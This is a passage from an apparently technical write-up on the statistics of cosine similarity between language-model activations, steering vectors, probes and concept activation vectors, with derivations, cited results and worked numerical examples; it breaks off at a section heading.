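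Sparse features can have the same effect even when variance is equal in every direction. Suppose each activation is the sum of 10 features with random signs, drawn at random from 4,096 perpendicular features of equal size. The standard deviation of the cosine is exactly 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016, but 97.6% of pairs have no feature in common and a cosine of 0. Nearly all the others share one feature and have a cosine of ±0.1, which is 6.4 standard deviations from zero. About 2.4% of unrelated pairs therefore pass a three-sigma threshold, nine times the rate under a normal distribution.

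### How much lengths vary

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured activation lengths in seven models on ten collections of text. The table gives the standard deviation of the length as a percentage of its mean, three quarters of the way through each model.

| Model | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens | Last prompt token |
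|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 479% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 365% | 15% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 221% | 14% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 150% | 16% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 140% | 13% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 126% | 90% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 100% | 21% | 53% |

Variation in activation length depends more on which tokens are included than on which model is used. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token's activation can be far longer than the rest, which strongly affects the variation measured over all prompt tokens. Lengths vary less after the first few positions. The variation also depends on the layer. In every model, lengths are most uniform after the last block. They are also fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen, but vary widely at most layers of Gemma, which Aparin and Gaintseva tentatively attribute to Gemma's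 extra normalisation steps.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports that activations have similar lengths, and so lie in a thin shell, in each of 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda compares one activation per prompt, so this result fits the small percentages for last prompt tokens in Llama and Qwen. It fits less well with the 53% for Gemma, because the 18 models include some Gemma models.

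Both works measure activations before centring, and a large shared mean makes their lengths look more constant than the centred lengths are. If the shared mean accounts for 90% of the average squared length, raw lengths could vary by only 5% even if the squared lengths of the centred activations had a standard deviation as large as their average. Nearly constant raw lengths are therefore weak evidence that r is constant in the formula for Σ.

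Extreme variation in length can also come from training. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) examines small looped models, which pass activations through the same layers several times. It reports that in one 44-million-parameter model the median length was 2,986 and the mean 63,347, and that at least 1% of tokens were more than 110 times as long as the median. Given that median and mean, and a maximum of 375,295, at least 4% of tokens must have been longer than 100,000. This model divided activations by their length before reading out a prediction, so the prediction itself put no limit on length. A version without that step had a median of 8 and a maximum of 390.

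A few tokens with long activation vectors can distort any statistic that pools tokens. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures outlier severity using the means and standard deviations of coordinates. In the median layer of the language model ModernBERT-Large, this measure was 4.3 times as large when each vector was first scaled to length 1, because the long vectors had inflated the standard deviations. In the protein model ESM3, whose vectors have similar lengths, the factor was only 1.1.

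Discarding the length of activations seems to lose little information about concepts. Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, and found that probes trained on unit-length activations were about as accurate as probes trained on raw activations. Probes that used only the length had close to chance accuracy.

### Tests of shape

Most published tests of normality check a property that matters little for the cosine. *Semantic Volume* (2025) reduces the dimension of sentence embeddings, then compares their squared Mahalanobis distances (squared lengths after whitening) with a chi-squared distribution. The fit had an R² above 0.8 for 90.5% of the sets of query embeddings and 71.4% of the sets of response embeddings. That is a lenient standard, because both axes of a quantile-quantile plot are sorted and even a poor fit gives a high R². More importantly, the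 whitened length of an elliptical vector is R, which cancels from the cosine, so elliptical embeddings could fail this test badly and still have the Gaussian null.

Singh (2026), in *RDQ*, tested each layer of Llama-3-8B for normality with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a sample with a normal curve. Singh reports that 27 of the 32 layers failed at the 5% level, but lists six layers as passing rather than five. One of the failing layers had two peaks. The data exclude the first eight tokens of each sequence, so the unusually long vectors at the first tokens did not cause these failures. However, Singh gives only one variance and one p-value per layer. If the test pooled coordinates with different variances, it would reject normality even for jointly Gaussian activations. By contrast, *Expected Attention* (2025) finds that hidden states have a single peak and are approximately Gaussian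 apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers.

The most relevant evidence comes from *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), which scaled a million activations per layer to length 1 and projected them onto many directions in three models. The projection of a unit-length activation onto a unit vector is the cosine between them, so these projections give the null distribution of the cosine between a fixed direction and a random token's activation. The excess kurtosis was close to zero for random directions. It was higher for directions learned by sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features, and highest for directions found by independent component analysis, which searches for non-Gaussian projections. One of these components responds to the word "after" and has an excess kurtosis of 298.

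An elliptical distribution can't easily produce this pattern, because all its projections have the same shape and differ only in scale. Dividing by the vectors' lengths changes the shapes, but far too little to explain the pattern unless variance is extremely concentrated. Near-normal projections onto random directions are not good evidence that activations are Gaussian, because a random direction mixes many features, and sums of many small contributions look normal whatever the contributions are. Researchers usually compare activations with meaningful directions, and the null for these can have very heavy tails.

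Residual connections may explain why training doesn't smooth the tails away. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) analyses these connections, which add each layer's output to its input. Mixing d coordinates densely would divide excess kurtosis by roughly d, but a residual connection also carries the old value forward. If the added term is roughly normal and has the same variance as the old value, the total variance doubles and the fourth cumulant stays the same, so the excess kurtosis falls only to a quarter. Repeated additions should still dilute it, and *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) finds higher kurtosis in early layers than in deep ones.

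Activations also appear to form clusters. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models language-model activations as a mixture of Gaussian regions, each with its own centre and its own few directions of variation. *DISCERN* (Segura-Kunsagi, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) fitted several distributions to the embeddings of each class in image classifiers. In both transformers tested, the embeddings of every class had roughly constant length and were concentrated around a mean direction. In convolutional networks, the classes were Gaussian on two simpler datasets. Image models can also have heavy-tailed lengths. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports them for the transformer SwinV2-B, but found lengths close to the Gaussian prediction in another vision transformer.

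A better test would check ellipticity directly. In *High-Dimensional Tests for Elliptical Models via Radial-Directional Dependence*, Zhang and Feng (2026) whiten the data with a robust estimate of the covariance shape, then correlate the logarithm of each vector's length with each coordinate of its direction. All these correlations are zero if the distribution is elliptical, however heavy its tails. The test combines the sum of their squares, which is sensitive to many weak correlations, with the largest one, which is sensitive to a few strong ones. It can miss cases where long vectors point along an axis with random sign, because their length is then related to the square of that coordinate but uncorrelated with the coordinate itself. Correlating log-length with the squared coordinates as well would help detect this dependence.

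### One per cent of long tokens

An example shows how wrong the plug-in variance can be. Let d = 4096. One per cent of token activations have norm 100 and lie along the first axis, with random sign. The rest are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere.

The first eigenvalue of the covariance is 0.01 × 100² + 0.99/4096 = 100.0002, and each of the others is 0.99/4096 = 0.00024. The total is 100.99, so

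PR ≈ 100.99² / 100.0002² = 1.02,

and the plug-in standard deviation is 1/√1.02 ≈ 0.99.

The true value needs only two cases. With probability 0.01² = 0.0001, both tokens are long and the cosine is 1 or −1. In every other pair at least one token is uniform on the sphere, so the mean squared cosine is 1/4096. Hence

E[cos²] = 0.0001 + 0.9999/4096 = 0.000344,

and the standard deviation is 0.019. The identity tr(M²) gives the same answer, since the long tokens add only 0.01 to the first eigenvalue of M. A Gaussian with the same covariance would have a standard deviation of 0.88, so using the exact Gaussian formula instead of the plug-in hardly helps.

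In the example, only about one unrelated pair of tokens in 10,000 has a cosine of at least 0.2 in magnitude, and nearly all of those cosines are ±1. The other pairs follow the isotropic null. The plug-in calculation puts a cosine of 0.2 only a fifth of a standard deviation from zero. A PR near 1, like those measured in some Qwen and Llama activations, is therefore compatible with a token-to-token null that is almost as narrow as 1/√d. The standard deviation of the vector lengths in the example is 495% of their mean, close to the 479% for all prompt tokens in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

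The random signs matter because, if every long token pointed the same way, the mean activation would have length 1 along the first axis. Centring, which should remove similarity between unrelated tokens, would then shift every ordinary token by one unit in the opposite direction and raise the cosine between two unrelated ordinary tokens to about 1/2.

### Averages of many tokens

If we compare averages of 1,000 tokens instead of single tokens, keeping the random signs, each average includes about 10 long tokens. These typically sum to around 100 × √10 ≈ 316 along the first axis, whereas the 990 ordinary tokens sum to a vector of length about √990 ≈ 31. Most averages therefore lie close to the first axis, and two unrelated averages usually have a cosine near 1 or −1.

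| Tokens in each average | Expected long tokens | SD of the cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.88 |

The plug-in standard deviation is 0.99 in every row because averaging n tokens divides the covariance by n and leaves PR unchanged. This value is about 50 times too large for single tokens and about 12% too large for averages over the most tokens.

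The central limit theorem explains the change. The average of n independent tokens with finite covariance Σ, minus its mean, approaches a Gaussian with covariance Σ/n, whatever the distribution of a single token. So the cosine between two centred averages approaches the Gaussian null for Σ, which has a standard deviation of 0.88 here. One dataset thus has two nulls. M governs comparisons between tokens, and Σ governs comparisons between large averages. (Comparing a large average with a single token gives a standard deviation of 0.095, from the product of their two direction matrices.)

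If tokens were elliptical and centred, the null for tokens and the null for averages of tokens would be identical. The characteristic function of a centred elliptical vector depends only on tᵀΣt. Averaging independent vectors multiplies their characteristic functions, and the product also depends only on tᵀΣt, so the average is elliptical with the same shape. A clear gap between the two nulls is therefore evidence that the tokens are not elliptical.

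Scaling every token's activation to length 1 before averaging would also remove most of the gap. The averages would then have covariance M/n, and their cosines would have a standard deviation of about 0.018. But this produces a different vector from the usual average, and a researcher who adds the usual average to activations needs the null distribution for that average.

When a few tokens supply most of the variance, the effective number of tokens, (Σr²)²/Σr⁴, is a better guide than the raw count n to whether the Gaussian approximation is adequate. Here r is a token's centred length, and the sums run over the tokens in the average. The effective number equals n when all the lengths are equal. In the example it is about 1% of n, so an average of 100 tokens has about one effective token. The long tokens are absent or cancel exactly in 46% of these averages. About 29% of pairs of averages have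 a cosine near ±1, nearly all the others have a cosine close to zero, and no Gaussian null describes both groups.

Even with 1,000 tokens, the signs of the long ones cancel exactly in about 13% of averages. The cosine's standard deviation is 0.84, already close to its limit, but 24% of pairs still have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, compared with about 1% in the limit.

The theorem also assumes that tokens are independent, but tokens from the same text are not. If tokens within a text share a topic, the effective sample size may be closer to the number of texts than to the number of tokens.

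Averaging over more texts doesn't remove a systematic difference between groups. Suppose every text begins with one token of length 100 along the same axis, always with the same sign, and the rest are ordinary tokens of length 1. The first token contributes 2 units along that axis to the average over a 50-token text and 1 unit to the average over a 100-token text, so a group of 50-token texts and a group of 100-token texts differ by 1 unit. The ordinary tokens contribute about 0.17 to the difference with one text per group, and less with more texts. If the texts in each pair of groups differed in length like this, two steering vectors built from unrelated pairs would have a cosine near ±1.

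## Steering vectors and probes: the covariance each one inherits

Researchers mostly compare steering vectors and probes rather than raw activations. They compute both from many activations, and the null distribution depends on how they do so. If the labels are meaningless, a steering vector has a covariance proportional to Σ, while a least-squares probe has one proportional to Σ⁻¹. With the 1/i spectrum in 1,000 dimensions, cosines between two such steering vectors have nearly five times the standard deviation of cosines between two such probes.

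### Differences of averages

Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to sort texts into two groups, of sizes n₁ and n₂, then subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. Because the labels are random, activations in both groups have the same mean and covariance Σ.

1. An average of n₁ independent activations has covariance Σ/n₁, and an average of n₂ has covariance Σ/n₂.
2. The two averages are independent, so the covariance of their difference is the sum, (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)Σ. The shared mean cancels.

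Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, give the general version, Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂, for groups with different covariances.

The sample sizes only rescale Σ, and cosine similarity does not depend on scale. For two steering vectors built from separate texts, the plug-in variance is therefore 1/PR, whether each group has 100 texts or 100,000. More texts make the vectors shorter and their distribution closer to Gaussian, but they do not narrow this null distribution. With the 1/i spectrum, the plug-in standard deviation stays at 0.171.

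If the groups have different covariances, their relative sizes matter. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) fixes the number of concept examples at n₂ and lets the reference group grow without limit. The covariance then approaches Σ₂/n₂, so only the spread of the concept examples counts. If those examples are short sentences from one template, a Σ estimated from ordinary web text is the wrong matrix.

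Paired designs need yet another covariance matrix. Zeng and colleagues built each steering vector from 100 minimal pairs, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", or two opposite edits of the same image. Each vector is the average of 100 differences, so its null covariance is 1/100 of the covariance of a single difference. Randomly flipping the signs of the differences reproduces this null covariance. Subtraction cancels whatever both members of a pair share, such as the person in the picture. If the choice of subject causes most of the variance in raw activations, the participation ratio (PR) of those activations could be far from the PR of the differences.

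### Least-squares and ridge probes

Let X be the matrix of centred activations, with one row for each of n texts, and let y hold labels of 1 or −1, again set by coin toss. The least-squares probe is w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Given the activations, the labels have the identity as their covariance, so

Cov(w) = (XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀX (XᵀX)⁻¹ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ ≈ Σ⁻¹/n.

Random labels give a probe its largest weights along the directions in which activations vary least, because a weight there must be large to change the prediction. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the total variance of these weights as the noise variance times the sum of the inverse eigenvalues of XᵀX, and the smallest eigenvalues contribute most to that sum.

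For Gaussian activations, the shape Σ⁻¹ is exact for any n > d. Write X = ZΣ^(1/2), where Z has independent standard normal entries. Then w = Σ^(−1/2)(ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀy. Rotating the rows of Z doesn't change its distribution, so rotating (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀy doesn't change its distribution either. Therefore w is elliptical with shape Σ⁻¹, and the exact results for Gaussian vectors apply to it.

With the 1/i spectrum, the eigenvalues of Σ⁻¹ are 1, 2, …, 1000. Their sum is 500,500 and their squares add up to 333,833,500, so

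PR = 500,500² / 333,833,500 = 750,

and the plug-in standard deviation is 0.037. This is close to the isotropic 0.032, even though the activations are far from isotropic.

Most probes in practice carry a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression adds k times the squared length of w to the average squared error, which gives w = (S + kI)⁻¹Xᵀy/n, where S = XᵀX/n. *Statistical significance in high-dimensional linear models* (2012) gives the covariance, up to a constant, as

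(S + kI)⁻¹ S (S + kI)⁻¹, with eigenvalues λᵢ/(λᵢ + k)².

When the penalty k is zero, these variances are 1/λᵢ. When k is much larger than every λᵢ, they are nearly proportional to λᵢ, as for a steering vector. The probe and the steering vector then differ only in length, as Schnoor and colleagues point out for groups of equal size. For values of k in between, random labels produce the most variance in directions whose eigenvalue is near k.

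| Direction (1/i spectrum, d = 1,000) | PR | Null SD, separate data | Cosine with the mean difference, same meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, k = 0 | 750 | 0.037 | 0.52 |
| Probe, k = 0.01 | 885 | 0.034 | 0.72 |
| Probe, k = 0.1 | 406 | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| Probe, k = 1 | 106 | 0.097 | 0.98 |
| Probe, k = 10 | 41 | 0.156 | 1.00 |
| Mean difference | 34 | 0.171 | 1 |

The penalty changes the null standard deviation almost fivefold, so a cosine between two probes is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports it.

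The table assumes many more texts than coordinates, which is rare for large models. With fewer texts, a standard result from random matrix theory says that the average covariance has the same form, but with a larger penalty κ in place of k. It solves

κ · (1 − (1/n) Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)) = k.

For example, 200 texts and no penalty give κ ≈ 0.013 for this spectrum and a standard deviation of about 0.035. (With fewer texts than coordinates, many weight vectors fit the labels perfectly. The calculation is for the shortest.)

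### A steering vector against a probe

When one vector is a mean difference and the other a probe, neither PR is enough. The two-matrix formula, tr(Σ₁Σ₂)/(tr Σ₁ · tr Σ₂), measures how far the two vectors vary in the same directions, and here they vary in opposite ones. With Σ₁ = Σ and Σ₂ = Σ⁻¹, the product is the identity, whose trace is d, so

Var(cos) ≈ d / (tr Σ · tr Σ⁻¹) = 1000 / (7.485 × 500,500) = 0.00027.

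The cosine between a steering vector and an unpenalised probe has a standard deviation of 0.016, half the isotropic value of 1/√d. It can never exceed the isotropic value, because tr Σ · tr Σ⁻¹ is at least d² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A cosine of 0.1 is 0.6 standard deviations from zero for two steering vectors, 2.7 for two unpenalised probes, and 6.1 for one of each.

That calculation is for vectors from separate data. If a researcher fits both to the same texts and labels, the ridge probe is (S + kI)⁻¹ times the mean difference, up to a constant. Using expected values for the dot product and the lengths, and taking S ≈ Σ, the cosine is about

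tr[Σ(Σ + kI)⁻¹] / √(tr Σ · tr[Σ(Σ + kI)⁻²]).

The last column of the table gives its values. Even with meaningless labels and no penalty, it is 0.52, or 32 standard deviations on the scale for separate data.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares mean-difference and logistic-regression vectors for the same traits. The cosine between the two vectors, averaged over layers, was 0.94 to 0.99 for compassion in two models and for honesty in Llama, and 0.80 for honesty in Qwen. These values help in deciding whether the choice of method matters, but they aren't evidence that either vector represents honesty, because a strongly penalised probe would agree with the mean difference this well even on random labels.

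### How concept activation vectors vary

A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is the weight vector of a classifier that separates activations for examples of a concept, such as striped images, from activations for random reference examples. Different reference examples give different vectors, and Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) analyse this variation in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They hold the number n of concept examples fixed and let the number N of reference examples grow, because concept examples are scarce (about 50 per concept in one widely used image collection) and reference examples are plentiful.

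They prove that, for penalised logistic regression, √N times the deviation of the CAV from its limit approaches a normal distribution. Their central assumption is that the CAV converges to a limiting direction as N grows, and a milder one is that reference examples surround the average concept example on every side. They prove a similar theorem for the hinge loss, the default in the original software. For a mean difference, the total variance (the trace of the covariance) is exactly tr(Σ_z)/N, where Σ_z is the covariance of the reference activations. For a kernel classifier, which draws curved boundaries, they prove an upper bound that also falls as 1/N.

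Their experiments covered images, tables, text, and images paired with text. For each N from 10 to 300 they computed 50 CAVs from fresh reference samples, and they repeated the whole procedure ten times. They conclude that the variance falls roughly as 1/N everywhere. But the curves they fitted have the form a/N + b, and b is often far from zero. These are the fits for one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50:

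| Method | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.035 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Hinge loss | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

A pure 1/N law would divide the variance by 30. The variance of the mean difference falls by a factor of 21, which is fairly close, but the hinge-loss variance falls by only 37%. The theorems assume that the optimiser finds the exact minimum and that N is large, and either assumption could have failed here. The advice to use mean differences when a stable direction matters looks sound, and the case for it looks even stronger than the 1/N summary suggests.

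The proof for logistic regression also reveals which null a logistic probe inherits.

1. In the limit, fitting the CAV β amounts to reweighting the reference distribution by exp(β·z), where z is a reference activation. The reweighted mean equals x̄ − kβ, where x̄ is the average concept example and k is the penalty strength divided by n.
2. If the references are Gaussian with mean m and covariance Σ, this reweighting moves their mean to m + Σβ.
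3. Setting the two equal gives β = (Σ + kI)⁻¹(x̄ − m).

If the concept examples are in fact random draws, x̄ − m has covariance Σ/n, and β has exactly the same null covariance as a ridge probe. A logistic probe therefore inherits a covariance close to Σ⁻¹ when the penalty is weak and close to Σ when it is strong.

Researchers usually use a CAV to compute a *TCAV score*, the share of a class's inputs for which moving the activation along the CAV raises the class's score. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as N grows, because some inputs have almost no sensitivity to the concept and the sign of that sensitivity keeps switching. They recommend averaging several runs. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues instead replace the sign with a smooth function, which lets them fit one CAV to all the data. Under their Gaussian model, this matches the multi-run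 average and has about a third less variance when the concept has no influence.

The 1/N law describes how closely a CAV approaches its own limit. It doesn't imply that the null distribution of the cosine between two CAVs narrows, because the limits depend on which concept examples the researcher chose.

### When two vectors share data

Two steering vectors are often computed by subtracting the same neutral set. In the earlier case of emotion vectors from small models, sharing that set was enough by itself to push cosines up to about 1/2. The size of the effect depends on how large the groups are.

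Let a₁ and a₂ be the average activations of two groups of n₁ and n₂ unrelated texts, and let b be the average activation of n₀ neutral texts. The activations of all the texts are independent, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The two steering vectors are a₁ − b and a₂ − b.

1. Measured from μ, the three averages are independent with mean zero. In the dot product of the two vectors, only b appears twice, so the expected dot product is E|b − μ|² = tr Σ/n₀.
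2. The expected squared lengths are (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) tr Σ and (1/n₂ + 1/n₀) tr Σ.
3. Divide, treating the lengths as constant. The trace cancels:

E[cos] ≈ (1/n₀) / √((1/n₁ + 1/n₀)(1/n₂ + 1/n₀)).

The expected cosine is 1/2 when all groups are the same size. If n₁ = n₂ = n, it is n/(n + n₀), so it rises as the neutral set gets smaller. It is 0.09 when the neutral set is ten times as large as each of the other groups, and 0.91 when it is a tenth as large.

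When variance is concentrated, the expected cosine is lower. If all the variance lies in a single direction, every cosine is 1 or −1, and for Gaussian averages in equal groups the mean is (2/π) arcsin(1/2) = 1/3. The standard deviation is about (1 − ρ²)/√PR, which is the usual large-sample formula for a correlation ρ with PR in place of the sample size. For the 1/i spectrum and equal groups, this gives 0.75/√34.1 = 0.13. A cosine of 0.6 is then less than one standard deviation above its null mean of 0.5, whereas under the isotropic null it would be 19 standard deviations above zero.

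The same formula applies to CAVs, except that the shared group is the concept set. Suppose we label n₀ = 50 random images as a concept and compute two CAVs as mean differences, each with 5,000 fresh reference images (n₁ = n₂ = 5,000). Their expected cosine is 0.99 even though the concept images were chosen at random, so high reproducibility in this sense does not show that a direction is meaningful.

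Reusing a whole pool of texts with new random labels has a milder effect. The mean cosine is zero because the labels are independent, but both vectors inherit the sample covariance. This raises the variance of the cosine from 1/PR to about 1/PR + 1/T for mean differences from T texts, and to about 1/PR + 1/(T − d) for unpenalised probes. With d = 1,000 and T = 2,000, the standard deviation of the cosine between probes rises from 0.037 to 0.048.

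These calculations cover only chance differences between samples. A neutral set can also differ systematically from everything else, and making the set larger doesn't remove that difference. *Diversity by Design* (2025) describes the problem in genetics, where models predict how switching genes on or off changes a cell's activity. Researchers often score a prediction by correlating predicted and observed changes, both measured relative to the same untreated control cells. If the controls differ from all treated cells in some common way, every change contains that difference. A prediction that is just the average of all treatments then scores well. In simulations, its score rose with the size of the difference.

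Prompt format can have the same effect in language models. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a network to generate steering vectors from descriptions, and attributes similarities between vectors for different concepts to shared prompt templates and linguistic structure. Changing the format can also make vectors for one behaviour look unrelated. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors trained on the same datasets with different types of prompt. The highest values, 0.61 to 0.86, came from very similar prompts. But vectors that pointed in different directions tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, so a low cosine between them doesn't show that they do different things.

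### Emotion directions in a speech model

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) tests directly for shared data. The study uses Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, and recordings of ten speakers acting angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral. Each emotion direction is the average activation over 800 clips of that emotion minus the average for neutral clips.

Kuli first built every direction from all ten speakers. Kuli then split the speakers into two halves and compared directions from one half with directions from the other, so no voice contributed to both. At layer 24, the angry directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.65, while angry and surprise had a cosine of 0.60. The two happy directions had a cosine of 0.60, while happy and surprise had a cosine of 0.59. By contrast, the cosine between the two sad directions exceeded the cosine between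 sad and any other emotion by 0.58.

Cosines between the directions for different emotions were about a third lower with separate speakers than with shared ones. Kuli concludes that about a third of the apparent similarity came from shared speaker identity. That is probably an overestimate, because the split also gave the two directions different neutral recordings, which removes the shared baseline. It also left each direction with five speakers instead of ten, and noisier directions have lower cosines.

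To estimate the second effect, we scale the five-speaker directions to length 1. If speakers are independent draws, the cosine of 0.65 means that 0.65 of the squared length is common to all speakers and 0.35 is specific to the five. With ten speakers, the speaker-specific part halves to 0.175, so the squared length is 0.825. If surprise has about the same split and the speaker-specific parts of the two emotions are unrelated, the cosine between angry and surprise would be 0.60/0.825 = 0.73 with ten speakers and 0.60 with five. This 17% fall is about half of what Kuli observed, and would occur without any contribution from shared voices.

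By the same reasoning, directions averaged over unlimited speakers would have a cosine of about 0.60/0.65 = 0.92. The angry and surprise directions, measured as mean differences from neutral, really do point almost the same way, and Moshi's behaviour is consistent with this. When Moshi was steered towards angry, an emotion classifier gave its speech an average probability of 0.33 for happy and 0.18 for angry. Steering towards surprise also produced mostly happy speech, whereas steering towards sad worked.

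A probe gave a different picture. Tested on speakers it had not seen, it told angry, happy and surprised clips apart with 68% accuracy at layer 24, where guessing would give 33%. Activations therefore differ between these emotions, but mostly not along the large component that their mean differences share. (Kuli fitted the probe to the 30 leading principal components, so very low-variance directions can't explain this.)

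### Two real but unrelated concepts

Every null so far assumes that the labels are uninformative. A researcher comparing vectors for honesty and compassion can fairly object that rejecting such a null is irrelevant, because nobody doubts that both sets of labels are informative.

The objection is right when there is plenty of data. A steering vector is δ + ε, where δ is the true difference between the two group means and ε is sampling noise. For groups of n₁ and n₂ texts, the expected squared length of ε is (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) tr Σ. The random-label null describes only the direction of ε, which shrinks as the groups grow while δ does not. Two vectors for the same concept, built from separate texts, have a cosine of about |δ|²/(|δ|² + E|ε|²). If |δ|² is 4% of the total variance, this is 0.67 with 100 texts per group and 0.95 with 1,000. With 1,000 texts, noise hardly matters, and the agreement between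 the two vectors already shows that they are not just noise, so testing them against a noise-only null is redundant.

The rival null is that both concepts are real but unrelated. To make it precise, treat δ₁ and δ₂ as independent draws from a population of concept differences with mean zero and covariance Σ_c. A steering vector then has covariance

Σ_c + (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)Σ.

With few texts, the second term dominates and the random-label null is adequate. With many texts, the covariance approaches Σ_c, and the standard deviation of the cosine approaches 1/√PR, with PR now computed from Σ_c. Adding texts therefore widens the null if concepts differ in fewer directions than individual texts do.

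For unpenalised probes with plenty of data, w is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, so the covariance under the rival null is Σ⁻¹Σ_cΣ⁻¹. There is no general reason to expect Σ_c to be proportional to Σ, but if it is, this covariance is proportional to Σ⁻¹ and both nulls give the same answer.

Under the isotropic null for Moshi's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of 0.60 between angry and surprise is 38 standard deviations from zero. But if Moshi's emotion vectors were spread like those of the cybersecurity model, where the plug-in standard deviation was at least 0.43, the same cosine would be at most about 1.4 standard deviations from zero.

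The weak point of the rival null is the choice of population. Drawing other emotions tests whether angry and surprise are more alike than emotions usually are, while drawing arbitrary concepts tests whether they are more alike than, say, emotion and image size. Both tests are reasonable, and the same cosine can be significant in one but not the other. Zeng and colleagues' eight concepts are a small population of the second kind. Pairing each text vector with the image vectors of the other seven concepts gives 56 mismatched pairs per layer. These pairs are not independent, since each vector appears in seven of them, but their cosines are a better baseline for the matched pairs than 1/√d.

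Labels can also carry information about something other than the intended concept. In an experiment on bird photographs, *α-TCAV* compares two ways of computing a direction for an attribute of the birds. The simple difference of averages partly reflects species, since some species have the attribute more often than others. Taking the difference within each species and then averaging gives all the species equal weight and reduces this confounding. The two directions led to considerably different scores, and the gap became clearer as more data reduced the noise. If two attributes are common in the same species, their simple differences could have a high cosine for that reason alone. Comparing that cosine with a baseline from random labels, or from a population of equally confounded concepts, might not reveal the confounding.

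## Building the null distribution from a model's own data

The formulas so far require a covariance matrix, and the exact ones also assume that the vectors follow an elliptical distribution. A researcher can avoid both requirements by generating many pairs of unrelated vectors and recording the cosine of each pair. The spread of those cosines depends on which properties the generated vectors share with the real ones, so each method of generating them tests a different hypothesis.

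| Construction | What it preserves | Hypothesis it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random directions | Only d | One vector is uniform on the sphere and independent of the other |
| Draws from N(0, Σ̂) | Variances and correlations of the coordinates | The vector is a Gaussian draw with covariance Σ̂ |
| Directions within the top k principal components | The subspace, but not the unequal variances inside it | The vector is a uniformly random direction in that subspace |
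| Relabelling | Activations, group sizes and fitting method | The labels have nothing to do with the activations |
| Sign-flipping of pairs | Every paired difference, apart from its sign | The two members of each pair could equally well be swapped |
| Mismatched pairs | The full distribution of vectors from each source | The two sources are independent from text to text |
| Library of unrelated concepts | The whole recipe, including any bias common to all concepts | The pair is typical of pairs in the library |

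### Random directions with the model's covariance

The null distribution that Imhof's method computes by integration can also be simulated by drawing from N(0, Σ̂), where Σ̂ is the covariance estimated from a sample. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, uses Gaussian draws as the main null for word embeddings, arguing that a Gaussian adds the least structure beyond the mean and covariance it matches. The draws have no clusters or heavy tails. A standard estimate of dimension, based on each word's 20 nearest neighbours, is 26 to 27 for two real sets of embeddings and 61 to 71 for their Gaussian counterparts. So a null that is accurate for typical cosines may still be inaccurate for the closest pairs, which are often the ones of interest.

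Estimating the covariance can go wrong in either direction. With fewer vectors than coordinates, Σ̂ has zero eigenvalues, the draws are confined to a subspace, and their cosines spread too widely. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes Σ̂ with a multiple of the identity, but this makes the null too isotropic. If the identity gets weight α, each direction's share of the variance changes from p to (1 − α)p + α/d. Squaring and adding gives

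1/PR after shrinkage = (1 − α)²/PR + (1 − (1 − α)²)/d.

For the 1/i spectrum in 1,000 dimensions, α = 0.3 lowers the plug-in standard deviation from 0.171 to 0.122. Quigley therefore compares the participation ratio (PR) of the draws with that of the data, and treats a null that misses by more than three standard deviations as having failed. One of the two nulls missed by 13 after scaling to unit length, though in a direction that made the findings conservative. (The draws can also be useless when massive activations dominate Σ̂, because nearly all of them then point along the same few coordinates, as Reblitz-Richardson found.)

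Quigley's secondary null shuffles each coordinate's values across words, which destroys the correlations between coordinates. In the earlier OLMo-3 example, the same kind of shuffle raised the PR from 14.7 to about 220, which would lower the plug-in standard deviation from 0.26 to 0.07.

Restricting random directions to the top k principal components replaces the whole spectrum with one number, k. If a fixed unit vector has a share s of its squared length inside the subspace, its component there has length √s. The cosine of that component with a random direction in the subspace has variance 1/k, so the cosine of the full vector has variance s/k. For a vector entirely inside the subspace, the standard deviation is 0.35 with k = 8 and 0.10 with k = 100, and researchers often have no strong reason to prefer one value of k to the other.

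### Isotropic draws cannot check the isotropic null

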